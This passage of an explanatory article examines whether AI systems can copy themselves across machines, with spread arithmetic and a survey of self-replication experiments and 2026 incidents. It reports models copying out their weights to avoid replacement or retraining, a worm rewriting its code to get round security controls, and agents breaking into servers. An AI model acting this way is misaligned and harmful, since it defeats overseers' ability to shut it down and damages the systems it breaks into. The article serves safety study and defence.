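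That judgment may not hold for long. If small models keep catching up with large ones as quickly as they have so far, a model with abilities that require a rack of expensive chips today might run on a home computer in about a year. Test scores may exaggerate how well small models do long, difficult work, but they are clearly catching up, and home computers are also getting more memory.

### Renting computers instead

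An AI with money could rent computers instead of breaking into them. The number of copies would then depend on how much each one earned. Suppose a copy runs on a chip that costs $2 an hour, or $336 a week, and earns $420 a week. The surplus is a quarter of the rent, so if the copies spend everything on renting more chips, their number can grow by 25% a week. It would double about every three weeks and go from one copy to about 100,000 in a year.

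At earnings of $336 a week, the population wouldn't grow, and below that it would shrink. Earnings would probably fall as more copies competed for the same work, so this growth would level off too. Rental companies could also close accounts they found suspicious. But a copy that paid its bills might last longer than one on a stolen machine, because there would be no owner wondering why their computer was slow.

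*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that builds on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, gives much higher numbers. In the scenario, self-copying AIs running without human oversight appear in mid-2026, after somebody openly releases a capable model. They reach about 100,000 instances by November, and 70% of them try to earn money. A more capable model leaks in early 2027, replaces most of the older AIs and brings the total to about a million.

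The population would have to double about every nine days to grow from one instance to 100,000 in five months, or every 15 days if it began with 100. Both rates are faster than in the rental example but extremely slow for a worm. The scenario is hypothetical, and as of early October 2026 nobody had publicly reported a population near that size.

### Copying against cleaning up

Whether a population of copies grows also depends on how fast people remove them. If owners and rental companies remove a fixed share of the copies in each period, the growth equation gains a second term:

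d*I*/d*t* = β*I* × (*N* − *I*)/*N* − γ*I*

The average copy then lasts 1/γ. If γ is larger than β, the average copy disappears before making a replacement, and the population shrinks. The table uses the early doubling times of the two worms, the transfer times at 100 megabits a second, and the growth in the rental example.

| What spreads | Doubling time without removal | Time from one copy to 1,000 | The population shrinks if the average copy lasts less than |
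|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 6 hours | 53 minutes |
| 13.5 GB model | 18 minutes | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 1 TB model | 22 hours | 9 days | 32 hours |
| Rented copies | 3 weeks | 7 months | 4.5 weeks |

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues note earlier findings that limited defences worked against computer viruses that spread slowly enough. Moore and colleagues thought worms spread too fast for this to help, and concluded that a defence against a worm would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all the routes across the internet. Repairing the machines took far longer. Most of those that the Code Red worm could infect were still vulnerable after sixteen days, and thousands were after six weeks.

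A very large AI might spread slowly enough for people to contain it. An operator who checked every server once a day could remove copies of the terabyte model faster than they multiplied over 100-megabit-a-second connections. Copying could be much faster over data-centre links, so defenders would have to rely more on suitable machines being scarce and closely watched by their owners. Daily checks would do little against the small model if it could double every 18 minutes, but they would help a great deal if each new machine took days of work, as in the experiment by Guan and colleagues.

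If people deleted 99% of the copies but left the machines vulnerable, the population would recover after 6.6 doublings, which would take about two hours for the small model and about six days for the terabyte model. A lasting solution would also require repairing the machines, so that the remaining copies had fewer places to spread.

A small model could therefore plausibly spread widely before people reacted, if it could take over machines quickly and many of the machines able to run it shared a security weakness. The largest models would usually spread much more slowly and to far fewer places. If the first general AI came from today's methods, it would probably be large, and people would then make smaller versions that could do the same work. So the risk of a sudden spread might be greater a year or two after general AI arrived than when it was first built.

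## Have AI systems copied themselves onto other machines?

AI systems have copied themselves onto other computers in several experiments since 2024. In each case, people had told the systems to do this or built them for it, and had prepared the machines that received the copies. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a language model spreading its own weights outside a test.

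To spread unaided, an AI has to get into another machine, send over its weights and its agent software (the program that lets a model run commands), and start the new copy. The experiments differ a lot in how much of this the AI had to do by itself.

### The Fudan claim

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI models had copied themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, open-weight models with about 70 billion weights each. They told each model to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

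The AI was not confined, although some people called this an escape. It could run commands on the computer, and it started in the folder that contained its own files. The computer had eight data-centre chips, enough to run both the original and the copy. In earlier trials the AI had copied itself to a second computer on a local network, but the researchers had set up both machines.

The result does show that the models could do fairly long technical work, sometimes taking more than 30 steps. In one failed trial, the AI ended its own run by shutting down its model server, which it suspected was blocking the new one. OpenAI and Google had reported that their own models couldn't replicate themselves.

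Pan and colleagues also reported that an AI could copy itself to avoid being shut down, but they had added code that detected the shutdown and told the AI to copy itself first. The AI was still following an instruction, so the test shows what a malicious person could arrange, not what an AI would do to survive. A follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reports that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves.

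### Testing one step at a time

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, starting a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The Institute tested models on these tasks separately and never on the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë* reports that the models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long.

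If each attempt is independent, an AI needs only about a 7% chance of success per attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That may be enough for an AI that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose account a rental company closes after the first failed identity check.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' success rate on its self-replication tests at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified versions of what an AI would have to do in practice, and AISI still considered real-world replication unlikely, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

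An AI is less likely to complete the whole sequence than any single step. With a 60% chance at each of five steps, for example, it would complete all five on the first try only about 8% of the time. The Institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't easily judge how closely the tasks resemble a real attempt.

As these scores rose, AI companies gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but had dropped it by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it can no longer delay a model's release.

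### Breaking in and making a copy

Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, combined the steps in May 2026. In each run, an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine and install a complete, working AI there. The prompt named the target and told the agent to get in, find login details and make the copy, but the agent had to find the weakness itself and decide how to exploit it.

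The targets were easy to attack. Each ran a web application that the researchers had built with one simple flaw, and none had the defences a company would normally use. The applications also stored the login details for the whole server, which real ones rarely do.

The researchers left out runs in which the model refused, so the table also gives the rates with refusals counted as failures.

| Model | Whose weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
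|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
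| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The best-known result is the rise in scores from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, in less than a year. But no Claude model copied itself. The agent couldn't reach the servers that hold Claude's weights, so the researchers gave it an open model's weights to copy instead. Headlines such as *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) are accurate for the Qwen models but not for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score.

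The rise also didn't come from better hacking, since Claude Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. But it transferred the weights in only eight of those runs and got a working copy in two. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at moving a very large file and getting the software to run. The experiment can't show whether newer models are better at breaking into well-defended computers, because these targets were easy even for the older one.

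### Through four countries

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. Each target had a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

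This is stronger evidence than the Fudan trials, because the AI had to break in each time and every copy could run without the original. But the researchers arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name, and every target had a suitable chip. If each step had the 33% success rate that this model achieved on the easiest target, three steps in a row would succeed without any retries only about once in 27 times.

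The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade also published a simulator of the worst case. The simulator gives about 13,000 copies after twelve hours, close to the result if every copy made another every 54 minutes and never failed. This is an upper limit because it also assumes an unlimited supply of machines as vulnerable as those in the test. If only one attempt in three worked, the same calculation would give about 47 copies.

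Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, but they didn't test this. Only a small fraction of internet servers have such chips, although that fraction is growing.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow described an experimental worm that had to find its own targets. They released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. This worm used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one data-centre chip, to work out a separate attack on each machine.

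The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for a week each. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine worked, but other copies could try again after a failure. Once it had control, it started a new copy 88% of the time. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

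It could also exploit flaws discovered after the model's training ended. Given public descriptions of such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three additional machines. Owners are often slow to install security updates, so many machines would still be vulnerable to a worm that can exploit a flaw within days of its publication.

Most of the copies behind the 62% figure, though, consisted of the agent software without the model. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with chips that could run the model, and in the main experiment every copy relied on a model running on shared chips that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Guan and colleagues say the shared chips may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single machine.

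The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, none had software to detect or block an attack, and any machine could reach any other. The researchers say even basic barriers between parts of the network would have slowed the worm substantially. They had also built tools for making copies, because the model made too many mistakes without them. They have withheld those tools and the model's name for safety reasons, which makes the result hard for others to check.

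The worm spread at a roughly steady rate and then slowed as the easier targets ran out, whereas Slammer and Code Red sped up at first. A network of 33 machines is too small to show what would happen on the internet, but the result is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that assume the number of copies will keep doubling.

### How security experts responded

Experts who commented on Palisade's study mostly accepted the result but doubted that it showed an immediate danger, because the file transfers were conspicuous and the weaknesses had been planted. Jeff Watkins told Live Science that self-replication was no longer purely theoretical. Jamieson O'Reilly, who specialises in testing computer defences, said that as far as he knew nobody had done this in the real world with a language model running on the machines it attacked. He said it had been technically possible for months, but Palisade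 was the first to document the whole process.

Air and colleagues reply that large transfers don't always look suspicious. Companies that work with AI routinely move models between machines, and are also the most likely to own the chips a copy needs. They cite a finding that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intruder, whereas each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make. This is a good argument about poorly watched networks, but neither Palisade nor the Toronto team tested the AI against an active defender.

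### Copies on cheap home devices

A more recent experiment suggests that a spreading AI might not need expensive chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights worked out how to run AI on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They also ran a model across 15 cheap television boxes, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*.

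Models with up to 30 billion weights, which might fit on the devices, could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in order. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence, but they were too big for the devices and had to run on separate computers. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the tests also left out some of the security that an AI would have to overcome.

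Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying systems might be possible soon afterwards. They expect such a system to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a thousand in about a month. People would have time to respond if they noticed, but few people check what a television box is doing. There would also be no way to shut down all the copies from one place.

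In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers this threat less new than it seems. Ordinary malicious programs have spread through badly protected home devices for years. Unlike those programs, an AI might adapt to devices its makers had never heard of.

### Ability and inclination

All these experiments test whether an AI can copy itself when somebody wants it to. That ability is enough to create some dangers, because a criminal or a government could tell one of the open-weight models that Palisade tested to copy itself. The smaller models run on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

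There is less evidence on whether an AI would start copying itself on its own initiative. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no model try to do so spontaneously. Air and colleagues review several tests in which models did try under particular conditions. Apollo Research found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that the developer would replace them. In another 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Without those documents, it did so in 0.5% of trials. Both experiments were staged and put no real weights at risk.

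Other cases are harder to interpret. Over half of the models in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of machines and were under pressure to keep a service working. An engineer with an overloaded service might well start extra copies too, so the models may have been trying to do the job rather than to survive. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls, although nobody had told it to. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which agents with conflicting programming tasks wrote self-copying malware within four hours to stop one another. It was ordinary malware and didn't contain the agents' own weights.

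Models also often refuse to replicate when asked. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second, and 327 of 421 in the third stage. The task was similar each time, so a model's refusals in one setting are a poor predictor of what it will do in another.

### The incidents of 2026

Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside organisations' computers during tests in 2026. Neither *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) nor *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK) mentions an agent copying its own weights, though that doesn't prove that none did. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. They could extend an attack to new machines without human help, but running code on a server is much easier than installing a large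 model there.

In his September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. The published experiments don't support such a strong forecast, because their targets were few and weak. When several large American organisations had computer failures in November, some people suspected a superintelligent AI, but investigators attributed the failures to ordinary technical faults.

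According to Albeu, engineers have so far contained such incidents by switching the models off. That works while the weights are only on the developer's own computers. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company, which already has the chips and software to run powerful models. An AI there might not need to break into anything or pay for a server. It would be in much the same position as the models at Fudan, which had their own files, a suitable machine and permission to run commands.
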